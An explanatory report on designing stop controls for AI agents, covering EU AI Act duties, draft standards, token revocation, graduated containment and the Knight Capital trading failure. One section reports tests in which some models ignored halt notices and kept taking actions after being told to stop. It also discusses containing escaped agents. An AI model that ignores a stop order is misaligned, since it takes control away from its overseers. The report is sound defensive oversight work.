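The AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a high-risk system between the company that provides it and the company that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must build the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and decide not to use the system. They must also be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, after which it must "come to a halt in a safe state".

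So a button that only ends the process would not be enough if it left the system in a dangerous condition. But the Act does not define "safe state". The definition in TS 8200 could help a provider argue that its system stops in one, though it has no special standing under the Act. Article 14 also requires oversight measures to be appropriate and proportionate, which leaves room for disagreement about how elaborate a stop a particular system needs.

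The article does not set a time limit or mention testing the stop. However, Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market and to ensure that they meet the Act's requirements, including those on oversight. A provider that sold a system without ever trying its stop procedure would therefore struggle to show compliance. Neither article requires the deployer to repeat the test in its own operations, where the procedure might depend on different staff and permissions.

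Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This is the clearest statement in any of these instruments of who must be able to act. Deployers must also monitor the system and, in the summary by the German engineering association VDE, suspend its use if risks or malfunctions arise. The legal threshold is met when a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a loss that falls only on the deployer would not be enough. The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

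If a provider has reason to think that a high-risk system already on the market does not conform to the Act, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and notify the authorities. Separate deadlines apply to reports of serious incidents.

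In the Act, "withdrawal" has a narrower meaning than in everyday talk about AI models. It means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so copies that business customers already use can keep running. A recall aims to have deployed systems returned, taken out of service or disabled. When Anthropic cut off all users' access to Claude Fable 5, the effect was closer to a recall.

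Article 20 makes the provider responsible for corrective action but does not require a remote off switch. If the deployer runs the software on its own machines, the provider may therefore have to rely on the deployer's cooperation.

### Which systems are covered, and from when

Articles 14, 20 and 26 cover only high-risk AI systems. These include AI used in sensitive fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and AI that forms part of products such as medical devices and machinery. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The Act therefore imposes no separate stop-button duty for general-purpose language models, but their providers have other obligations, and the European Commission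 can have a model withdrawn in some circumstances.

The same model can become part of a high-risk system depending on how it is used. If the shop used it to rank job applicants, that system would normally be high-risk, and Article 14 would apply. If the shop had set up the recruitment tool itself from a general-purpose chatbot, it could count as the provider and be responsible for providing the stop. The refund agent does not fall into a listed field merely because it can spend money, so an error that costs the shop $50,000 in an hour is outside these rules. The Act covers even a slow CV-sorting tool because it focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights. That focus makes it a poor guide to which agents most urgently need a stop.

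Borderline cases may become easier to judge. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The law firm Cooley identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III fields and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. Some systems already on the market by then will have a grace period. In December 2026, the AI Act therefore still allows a company to sell a high-risk system in the EU without a stop button, although safety law for a particular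 product may require one.

### The draft European standard on human oversight

European standards bodies are working on a standard for how providers can meet Article 14. They originally planned to cover human oversight, logging and transparency in one document, EN 18229-1. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 1 as a draft on logging alone, and oversight has moved to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3.

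According to its contents list, the draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in the edition from Germany's standards body, DIN, divides oversight into three kinds of measure: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. A provider has to identify risk scenarios before choosing among these measures. Later clauses cover the "reaction timeframe" and cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

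Those clauses address a problem that Article 14 leaves open. An agent can issue hundreds of refunds before a person has read the first alert, so a stop button alone would satisfy the wording of the law but prevent little of the harm. If the final standard ties each measure to the time a person has to react, the provider of such a system would have to show that a person can act soon enough or reduce the risk another way.

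Another part sets functional requirements for four kinds of intervention: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The first three match the verbs in Article 14, and the last corresponds to the halt in a safe state. The draft also has clauses on overload, on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, and on testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. This testing addresses a weakness in the overseer rather than the switch, because an overseer who believes the agent's refunds are correct will not press the stop button even if it works.

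BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* page says that the draft is primarily for organisations, in any sector, that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Following the standard would be voluntary, and a provider could meet the legal requirements in another way. But if the Commission cites the final standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

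According to DIN, the draft appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October. Under the original timetable, the legal duty would have begun five days before the draft appeared. The postponement lets providers use the finished standard to design their stop controls, if the standards bodies complete it well before December 2027.

### The instruments compared

The table treats NIST's framework and its generative AI profile as one instrument. The entries for prEN 18229-3 refer to the 2026 draft and could change.

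| Instrument | Is a stop required? | Who must hold the power? | Is a safe state defined? | Is there a time limit? | Is testing required? | Does the text bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and profile | Recommended | People to whom the organisation assigns it | No, though systems should "fail safely" | No, but response times are a metric | Recommended for safety in general | No |
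| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | A controllable system must accept and execute instructions | An authorised controller, human or not | Yes | No figure, only "reasonable" limits | Includes verification and validation of control | No, unless a contract or company policy adopts it |
| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | No, guidance only | No binding rule | No binding definition; extends TS 8200 | No binding limit | No | No |
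| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems, where appropriate and proportionate | People assigned to oversight | No, though the system must halt in one | No | Yes, before sale, through Article 9 | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Disabling, withdrawal or recall, if that is the necessary correction | Provider | No | "Immediately" | No | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer must suspend use when a risk arises | Deployer, with competent and authorised overseers | No | No figure | No | Same dates |
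| prEN 18229-3 (draft) | Has requirements for a transition to a safe state | "Designated persons" | Has a clause on reaching one | Has a clause on reaction time | Has a clause on testing for automation bias | No, but may give a presumption of conformity |

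## Choosing where to place the stop controls and how much to stop

Neither NIST's framework nor the AI Act specifies where in a system a stop should act. Designers can choose from many places, which Feldgoise and colleagues call intervention levels. These range from the hardware a system runs on to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level offers narrow and broad actions. On the network, for example, an operator can temporarily block one address or cut the connections between many. Broader actions tend to disrupt more uninvolved people.

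The choice also depends on the incident. To stop a malicious customer of a commercial model, a provider could filter the customer's address or restrict access to the model. If an agent has escaped its test environment unnoticed, different organisations may have to coordinate several broader stops. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, whoever orders a stop may need to know where the incident originates, which effective action is least disruptive, who controls that action, and how to verify that it worked. The shop can answer most of these questions for its refund agent before anything goes wrong.

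### Eight levels, from one session to the power supply

The times in this table assume that the person responding already has the access and authority to act.

| Level | Who can act | How fast it works | What keeps running | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | Deployer, or provider of a hosted agent | Seconds, though a tool call in progress may finish | Other sessions and queued jobs | One complaint stays half handled |
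| User account or key | Whoever runs the gateway or issued the key | At the next request, if the gateway checks each one | Work the system has already accepted | Everything else that uses the account or key |
| Tool permission | Deployer, or the firm that runs the tool | At the next call, if something checks each one | The model and all other tools | Every task that needs the tool |
| Agent's credentials | Whoever issued them | Seconds to hours, depending on the tokens | Submitted requests, and jobs with their own credentials | Other programs that share the credentials |
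| Outbound network access | Deployer or cloud host | Seconds | Local computation and jobs on other machines | Logging and monitoring, unless they have a separate route |
| Model endpoint | Whoever runs the gateway or model service | Seconds to minutes | Scripts, queued jobs and tools that don't need the model | Every product that uses the endpoint |
| Inference cluster | Whoever runs the model, or the cloud host | Usually minutes | Tools and jobs on other machines | Service for every customer of the cluster |
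| Power | Data centre operator; a utility for grid power only | At once for an unplugged server, much later if backup power takes over | Anything hosted elsewhere | Everything else on the same supply |

To stop a session, the operator selects the run and cancels it. The agent loop then makes no further calls to the model and tries to interrupt any running tool, but the interruption is unreliable. Khan found that whether it worked depended on how the developer had written the tool and in which programming language. Some tools that stopped cleanly in Python completed their action in JavaScript after the caller had seen the cancellation.

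The gateway can block an account or key by refusing any caller on a blocklist. This suits a customer who has learned to trick the agent into paying refunds, but it only works if the system can tell that customer from the others. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that a provider can identify its paying customers more easily than the people who use those customers' applications. If the model's provider can't tell one of the shop's customers from another, it has to block the whole shop. For the same reason, the June 2026 order to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models led to what *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) calls a de facto global shutdown.

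A tool permission lets the shop stop refunds and keep the rest of the service running. The operator changes the refund rule from "allow" to "deny", and the software that checks tool calls rejects the next refund call. This is probably the best first step for a fault confined to refunds. It fails if the agent has another way to send money, such as a general-purpose command line on a machine that stores the payment key.

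Cutting outbound network access works even if nobody knows which credentials an agent holds. The operator changes the firewall rules so that the agent's machine can reach only approved addresses, and closes existing connections. OpenAI used network limits to contain Astra, a model it wanted to keep studying. According to Perez, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with the model where that work did not meet stricter security controls, and moved the model to isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access.

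The endpoint is the address where software sends requests to the model. *AI Kill Switch* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes three ways to close it. The gateway can answer every request with a prepared fallback message, a software setting can send all traffic to a process that does not use AI, or the operator can remove the model from the network's routing. The guide recommends that closing the endpoint take a single action instead of a 15-step procedure. With the prepared message, a chatbot's users don't see an error screen, but an agent loop could process the message as the model's output and keep running. The loop therefore also needs a signal to halt.

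Closing the endpoint does not stop software that contacts the inference servers directly. An operator stops the servers themselves by setting the number of model copies to zero in the software that manages the cluster. Killing the servers one at a time may not work, because that software usually replaces any that fail. The shutdown command should also have an access route separate from the application, so that it still works when the application is overloaded or an intruder controls it.

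Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, rank responses to an out-of-control system in six steps and put disconnection from the electrical grid last, as the least precise and most costly. Disconnection may not stop the computers, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Cutting the power therefore has to include the batteries and generators, which normally requires the operator's help. It also requires knowing which building to switch off, and this is harder when a model is being run rather than trained. Running a model takes far less computing power, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect. Cutting power at one site also does not affect copies outside the operator's control.

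### Why a revoked credential can keep working

An agent usually logs in once with its main password or key and receives a token, a temporary pass that other services accept until it expires. A service may check only that the token is genuine and still in date, without asking the issuer whether anyone has revoked it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains that asking the issuer requires another trip across the network, which slows every transaction. Disabling the agent's account therefore stops it from obtaining new tokens, but the one it already has may still work.

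Token lifetimes vary widely. Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default, and an application that relies on one may keep admitting a user until the token expires, even after an administrator revokes the user's access. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, issues temporary credentials that last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, according to its *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

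Suppose the shop's agent is paying out wrong refunds at $50,000 an hour. It received a token at 14:00, and the shop disables its account at 14:10. If the payment service checks only the expiry time, the loss after revocation depends on the token's lifetime:

| Token lifetime | Token expires | Time it still works | Wrong refunds after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 14:15 | 5 minutes | About $4,200 |
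| 1 hour | 15:00 | 50 minutes | About $41,700 |
| 12 hours | 02:00 the next day | 11 hours 50 minutes | About $591,700 |

A token that lasts *L* minutes and is *t* minutes old when it is revoked keeps working for another *L* − *t* minutes. If the revocation comes at a random moment, that averages half the token's lifetime. With a one-hour token, the shop would lose an average of $25,000 over 30 minutes, five times the loss it had decided it could accept. With a 15-minute token, it would lose an average of $6,250 over seven and a half minutes, which is still more than it had decided to accept.

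A service can close this gap by checking permissions on every request. AWS does this for its own services, so requests fail once an administrator has removed all permissions from the credentials they use. The change may take a few minutes to spread, so the shop might still lose $2,500 in three minutes.

An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that the button for revoking active sessions blocks everyone who took on the role before the operator pressed it or within about 30 seconds afterwards, but not anyone who takes it on later. An agent whose software automatically requests new credentials could therefore regain access within a minute. The shop has to end the agent's current session and also prevent the agent from taking on the role again. It should also give the agent its own role,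 because revocation cuts off everyone who shares the role and can make them lose unsaved work.

Another remedy is to notify services when access changes. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation lets participating applications reject a token soon after an administrator revokes it. Microsoft also extends the lifetime of those tokens to as much as 28 hours, so a prompt stop depends on the revocation reaching the application. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a shared protocol for passing such notices between organisations. It also proposes limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, in case a notice arrives late. If the shop's token allowed 20 refunds of at most $100 each, the agent could lose no more than $2,000 with it, however fast it worked.

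All these remedies become harder to apply when an agent delegates work. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes revocation down a chain of agents as largely unsolved. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that cancelling the first token may not be enough, because the agent may have already used it to create another token, start a lasting job, or prepare a transaction that can complete without checking the token again. Its proposed protocol counts each of these as open or unknown until there is evidence that it has ended, which is a sensible rule for a manual checklist too.

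Revocation can't recall a request that the payment firm has already received. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that only coordination with the service carrying out the request can prevent its effect. The shop should therefore arrange in advance a way to ask the payment firm to hold or cancel transactions.

### Keeping the stop outside the model's reasoning

The simplest stop would be a message telling the agent to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* tested this by sending agents a halt notice during a routine server check. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of their 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in a command's output, and in all 20 runs where it appeared as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it only after finishing the job. On the same test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16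 of 20 runs.

The experimenters then put the stop in the software around the model. An interceptor scanned every tool result for the halt notice and, when it found one, ended the loop before the model had another turn. It stopped all 120 runs across six models. When the models decided for themselves whether to stop on the same task, they stopped in only 28 of 120 runs and took 195 further actions after the notice. The interceptor's perfect score is unsurprising because it doesn't need the model's cooperation, but the test confirmed that it worked with real models and never triggered in 60 runs without a notice.

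These were older models, and newer ones may obey more often. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs in the comparison, so TechTarget overstates the problem when it claims that an agent will ignore a kill switch whenever it has the option. Even if agents usually obey, an operator who has to stop a system in seconds needs an outside control that works the same way whichever model is running.

Moving the stop control from the model to the agent framework may not be enough, since the frameworks' own stop functions failed in Khan's tests. Khan's SoundGate is a separate program that every external action must pass through. It holds actions while a person decides, and it blocks rejected actions, repeats of completed actions, and any further actions from a cancelled run. In tests on all six frameworks, it blocked every kind of failure Khan had measured and added about one millisecond to each change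 the agent made.

SoundGate's guarantee holds only if every action goes through the gate. A tool that can reach the payment firm directly would bypass the gate, just as an agent running outside the intercepted loop would never trigger the interceptor. The agent's credentials must also not allow it to change the gate's rules.

### Graduated responses, from throttling to shutdown

A company whose only switch is drastic may hesitate to use it. O'Brien and colleagues made this a central argument of their 2023 paper, which adapted incident response from cybersecurity to advanced AI models. They proposed that developers prepare five groups of "deployment corrections": restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. Developers can combine these to suit the incident and trigger them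 by hand or automatically. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the idea and stresses that it depends on continuous monitoring and on thresholds for acting. The AI Kill Switch Act is similarly graduated.

For the refund agent, a graduated response could have five steps:

- **Throttle.** The gateway allows ten refunds an hour, which limits the loss while staff investigate.
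- **Disable a capability.** The agent loses its refund tool but continues to answer questions.
- **Suspend.** The agent takes no new actions, but the shop keeps its memory and list of open cases so that it can resume.
- **Revert.** The shop returns to last week's instructions or model version.
- **Shut down.** The shop ends the agent's processes, revokes its credentials and cancels its queued jobs.

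Responses do not have to follow these steps in sequence. Reverting to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault. When that is unclear, O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing previous versions as well. Throttling makes sense for a harm that grows with volume, such as spam, but it is a poor response to an agent that could do severe damage with a single action.

Shutdown is more likely than a narrower restriction to break customers' applications, which in some industries could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more businesses depend on them. They note that Microsoft pulled its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, before either was widely relied on. Narrower options would make it easier for a company to act early on uncertain evidence.

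In a graduated response, staff can lose time by starting with too weak a measure. While the shop's agent is overpaying at $50,000 an hour, each minute spent on a measure that doesn't work costs more than $800. Staff should choose where to start based on how fast the harm is happening and whether anyone can reverse it. If they don't know the cause, it is often better to stop too much and restore functions as they rule them out.

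Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, apply the graduated idea to a running agent. Their framework, developed at the bank Barclays, watches an agent's plans and actions and chooses among four levels of containment:

| Level | What happens to the agent | In the middle of a payment run |
|---|---|---|
| State-preserving monitoring | It keeps working under closer watch, and people check high-risk decisions | Payments continue, some after approval |
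| Planning intervention | It finishes its current task but can't make new plans until someone has reviewed it | The rest of the run may go out |
| Tool restriction | It loses some tools or gets read-only versions | It can read invoices but not pay them |
| Execution isolation | It moves to a controlled environment with simulated tool responses | It appears to pay, but no money moves |

Wang and colleagues warn that ending an agent abruptly can corrupt its state, leave critical tasks incomplete or disable oversight of other agents. For example, stopping a trading agent between two offsetting trades leaves the bank exposed to price changes. Wang and colleagues therefore reserve emergency termination for critical violations that the four levels have failed to contain. This rule is too restrictive for fast, irreversible harm, which may occur before anyone finds out that a milder measure has failed.

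The evaluation of MI9 did not test the main argument for graduated containment, because it did not compare the condition of an agent's work after graduated containment with its condition after a hard stop. On 1,033 simulated cases that language models wrote and judged, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 58% of attempts as they happened.

### Three ways to stop a batch of payments

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on to bring them to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings them to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

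Braking a machine with its motor can stop it sooner than cutting the power, which may leave a heavy drum spinning for some time. The same choice arises with an agent, although the categories were not written for software. Suppose the shop's agent is paying 200 suppliers and has completed and recorded 100 payments. The payment firm has accepted the 101st, but the agent has not yet received the confirmation.

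In a category 0 stop, an engineer kills the agent's processes and cuts its network access, which prevents payments 102 to 200 from going out. The shop's records show 100 payments, but the firm has made 101, so anyone who restarts the batch from those records will pay supplier 101 twice. The system is not in a safe state until someone checks with the firm. Giving every payment a unique reference reduces this risk if the firm rejects repeated references.

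In a category 1 stop, the payment gate immediately refuses payment 102 and all later payments. The software then waits up to 30 seconds for confirmation of payment 101, records it, and saves the list of 99 unpaid suppliers. After that, it revokes the payment key and ends the agent's processes. The shop's records now match the firm's. If no confirmation arrives in time, the software ends the processes anyway and marks payment 101 as unknown. Without that deadline, an unresponsive payment service could keep the agent running indefinitely.

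A category 2 stop is the same except that the agent keeps its processes, memory and credentials. Staff can query a doubtful invoice and then let the agent continue with number 102. However, the agent can still do anything that the payment gate does not control, so this would be the wrong way to stop an agent that an intruder is directing. LangGraph can also repeat completed actions when a run resumes, so the agent might pay the first suppliers again if the developer had written the whole batch as one step. In Khan's tests, frameworks that kept a record of completed work did not have this fault.

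A category 0 stop doesn't save any money on payment 101, which had passed its commit point before anyone acted. The priority is to block payment 102 at once, and a category 1 stop can do that just as quickly. A controlled halt with a short deadline is therefore the better default for most business agents. Category 0 is better if the gate itself may have failed, or if the agent could do serious damage during those 30 seconds.

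### Failing closed and failing open

Stop controls can break as well. A control fails closed if a fault in it blocks the action it governs, and fails open if the fault lets the action proceed. TechTarget recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode if it loses its connection to the kill switch. The shop could do this with a payment permission that expires after 60 seconds unless the control system renews it. If the connection fails, refunds stop within a minute without anyone sending a command. But a brief network fault also stops refunds, and an attacker who can break the connection can shut the service down.

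The same system may need to fail closed in some places and open in others. The software in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* treats a notice it can't interpret as an order to stay out. But when the developer added the notices to Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing groups of servers, the check was designed to let changes through if it failed. Otherwise, a fault in an advisory notice could have blocked changes to the whole cluster, including the ones needed to repair it.

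The better choice depends on which is worse in a particular use, a wrong action or no action:

| Use | If the control fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying refunds | Fail closed and hold payments for staff | A late refund is easier to put right than a wrong one |
| Answering questions about opening hours | Fail open for a limited time | Mistakes are usually cheap, and customers still get answers |
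| Screening card payments for fraud | Let small payments through and hold large ones | Blocking every sale could cost more than a few small frauds |
| Monitoring risk on a trading desk | Block new trades but allow those that reduce risk | Traders shouldn't take new risks unsupervised, but may need to close old positions |
| Ranking emergency patients | Hand over to clinical staff at once | Patients can't wait for a repair, and an unchecked ranking could be dangerous |

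The hospital can't safely choose either option unless it has enough staff to rank patients by hand.

A provider faces a similar problem when it stops a model that other organisations depend on. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a developer limits use of a model for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In another, the developer withdraws the model from these customers too, because attackers might break into their accounts and continue the misuse. Safety-critical customers therefore need a fallback that does not depend on the same model, even if the provider has promised them an exemption.

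## Deciding who may stop the system and what triggers a stop

Each of these controls needs someone authorized to use it and a rule for when to use it. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" with a kill switch.

### Who may stop and who may restart

The authority to stop the system should belong to a role, such as duty engineer, and a named person should fill that role whenever the system is running. Giving this authority to "the engineering team" is risky because each member can assume that another is dealing with the problem.

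The duty engineer needs working access to the controls and written permission to stop the system first and explain afterwards. If the shop's engineer must get a director's consent, the refunds continue until someone reaches the director. There should also be a deputy with a separate login, who could receive the alert and the authority to stop the system if the engineer has not acknowledged the alert within three minutes. Similarly, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), the EU's technical rules for algorithmic trading, calls for separating tasks and depending less on a single person or unit.

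Restarting an agent should require approval from someone other than the engineer who stopped it. That engineer may not know whether the cause is gone, and the manager receiving more and more complaints wants the agent running again. If the engineer can also approve the restart, the manager has to pressure only one person.

A mistaken stop usually costs an outage, while a mistaken restart brings the incident back, so it makes sense to let many people stop the system and few restart it. The obvious objection is that more people will then stop it by mistake, or out of spite. The shop can limit that risk by matching the authority to the size of the stop:

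| Stop | Who may order it alone | Who may approve the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one refund | Any complaints clerk | Shift supervisor |
| Disable the refund tool | Shift supervisor or duty engineer | Head of payments |
| Shut down the agent and revoke its credentials | Duty engineer or deputy | Head of operations |
| Cut off the model for all the shop's products | Duty engineer or deputy, who tells a director at once | A director |

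This arrangement suits a business where an outage is mainly an inconvenience. If an outage would be dangerous, as in a hospital, whoever can order a stop should also know whether staff can take over the system's work.

### What each minute of delay costs

A simple model shows why prior approval is so expensive. Exposure, meaning the number of actions that get through before the stop takes effect, equals the action rate multiplied by the sum of three times:

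*exposure = action rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)*

Detection time runs from the start of the fault to the alert. Decision time runs from the alert to the order to stop, and propagation time runs from the order until the last agent halts.

Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each make six tool calls a minute, or 1,200 calls a minute in all. If people notice the fault after four minutes, take ten to decide and need one more for the stop to spread, 18,000 calls get through. An automatic stop that detects the fault in half a minute and needs no decision lets through 1,800. Other arrangements fall in between:

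| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Calls let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led stop | 4 min | 10 min | 1 min | 18,000 |
| The same, with a faster switch | 4 min | 10 min | 0.5 min | 17,400 |
| The same, but the engineer may act alone | 4 min | 2 min | 1 min | 8,400 |
| Automatic alert, and the engineer may act alone | 0.5 min | 2 min | 1 min | 4,200 |
| Automatic stop | 0.5 min | 0 min | 1 min | 1,800 |

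Letting the engineer stop the system alone prevents 9,600 calls and requires only a rule change, whereas halving the propagation time of the human-led stop prevents only 600. Once the stop is automatic, propagation accounts for two thirds of the exposure, so a faster switch becomes worth the engineering effort.

The model counts all calls, though most may be harmless. If one call in a hundred pays a wrong refund, the human-led stop lets through 180 wrong refunds and the automatic stop 18. The model also assumes a constant action rate. Agents that can create child processes may speed up during an incident, so more harm would occur in the later minutes than in the earlier ones. Average times can also mislead, because the worst losses are likely to occur when the duty engineer can't be reached, such as on a night when their phone is off.

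### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading is the closest tested precedent, since trading firms have long run software that spends money faster than anyone can monitor. The best-known failure happened on August 1, 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that then accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

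Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, the firm installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered this stop and had not retested the function. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

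When the market opened, orders with that flag activated the old function on the eighth server. While handling 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders, which produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

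From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy.

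Detection took little of the 45 minutes, at least by the SEC's account. Knight spent most of the time looking for the fault while the router stayed connected. In one attempted fix, which this report would call a rollback, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too, which made the problem worse. Knight needed to stop the router, but its engineers had no procedure for doing so. The SEC found that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

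One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. But the firm's compliance review had only listed existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. An organization could follow ISO/IEC 42001 and still make the same omission.

### The duties of trading firms

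A US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC adopted it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. The firm must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight paid $12 million to settle SEC charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

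The EU's trading regulation, RTS 6, comes closer to requiring a kill switch. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at every venue it connects to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, describes the ability to cancel orders as essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

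The American rule requires controls that block orders before they reach the market, and the European rule also requires a way to cancel orders that have reached it but have not been filled. Neither control can undo a completed trade, which has passed its commit point. Cancelling open orders would not have reversed Knight's 4 million trades, but blocking new orders after the first minute would have prevented most of them. An AI agent that makes payments likewise needs controls that block new payments and cancel pending ones before they complete.

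FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, includes a question about what controls, "such as kill switches", firms use against misbehaving algorithms. FINRA has found that some firms still set unreasonable capital limits or rely on vendors' tools without understanding how they work. The US rule itself requires brokers, with limited exceptions, to keep direct and exclusive control over their own safeguards. The same principle would be sensible for a business that rents its AI model from a provider and assumes the provider will notice when something goes wrong.

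The comparison with AI agents is limited because a program can check a trading order's price and size against set numbers, but an agent's e-mail to a customer has no price or size to check. Errors in the e-mail will therefore be harder to detect automatically.

### Automatic stops, human stops and stops with review

Speed is the main argument for an automatic stop. Knight's router was making almost 1,500 trades a second, far too many for anyone to judge individually. An automatic stop also doesn't depend on someone who may be tired or worried about how a manager will react to a false alarm, and people can set its limits when nothing is going wrong.

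An automatic trigger reacts only to what someone has chosen to measure. A cap on refunds per hour or a block on repeated payments is easy to automate. But *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control*, an article by the security vendor Indusface, points out that an AI system can stay online while its answers get worse. A customer-service bot might keep quoting a policy that the company has changed. A count of refunds or payments would miss that, but an employee reading the transcripts might catch it. Automatic stops also go off by mistake, and an attacker who learns what triggers one can use it to shut the service down.

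Human judgement is more valuable when harm builds slowly, when the evidence is ambiguous, or when the outage is itself dangerous. In Indusface's example, switching off a bank's faulty fraud-detection model stops it from blocking honest customers but also removes a defence against fraud. Somebody has to know whether another screening method is ready. The weakness of relying on people is automation bias, and after enough false alarms they stop reading the alerts.

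When harm is fast and easy to count, it is usually best to stop the system automatically and have a person review the stop. The system then stays off while the reviewer decides whether to restart it, so a slow decision prolongs the outage but not the harm. The SEC's staff allow something similar in trading, according to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Issues First Set of FAQs on Rule 15c3-5*. Once a limit has blocked orders, the broker may consider raising it under its supervisory procedures and should record its reasons. The broker's staff may, however, raise the limit each time it gets in the way and never lower it again. FINRA asks firms whether they have automated controls that promptly reverse temporary changes.

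If false alarms are frequent, the automatic step can be milder, so that a false alarm slows the service without halting it. Suppose the 200 agents slow to a tenth of their normal rate 90 seconds after the fault begins, and a full stop ordered by a person takes effect ten minutes after that. The agents make 1,800 calls before they slow down and another 1,200 before they stop. The total of 3,000 is a sixth of the human-led figure.

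### How likely an incident has to be

People may have to decide on a stop before they have all the information, as the Berkeley researcher Mark Nitzberg told Hall. A threshold tells them how much evidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the incident is real, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *H* the net harm that a stop would avert if the incident is real. Stopping gains *H* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile on average when

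*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or, rearranged, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose an incident would do $1 million of damage and any stop costs $50,000. Then *C* is $50,000 and *H* is $950,000, and the threshold is 50,000 / 1,000,000, or 5%. If the probability of an incident is 10%, stopping saves $50,000 on average, but if it is 2%, stopping loses $30,000 on average.

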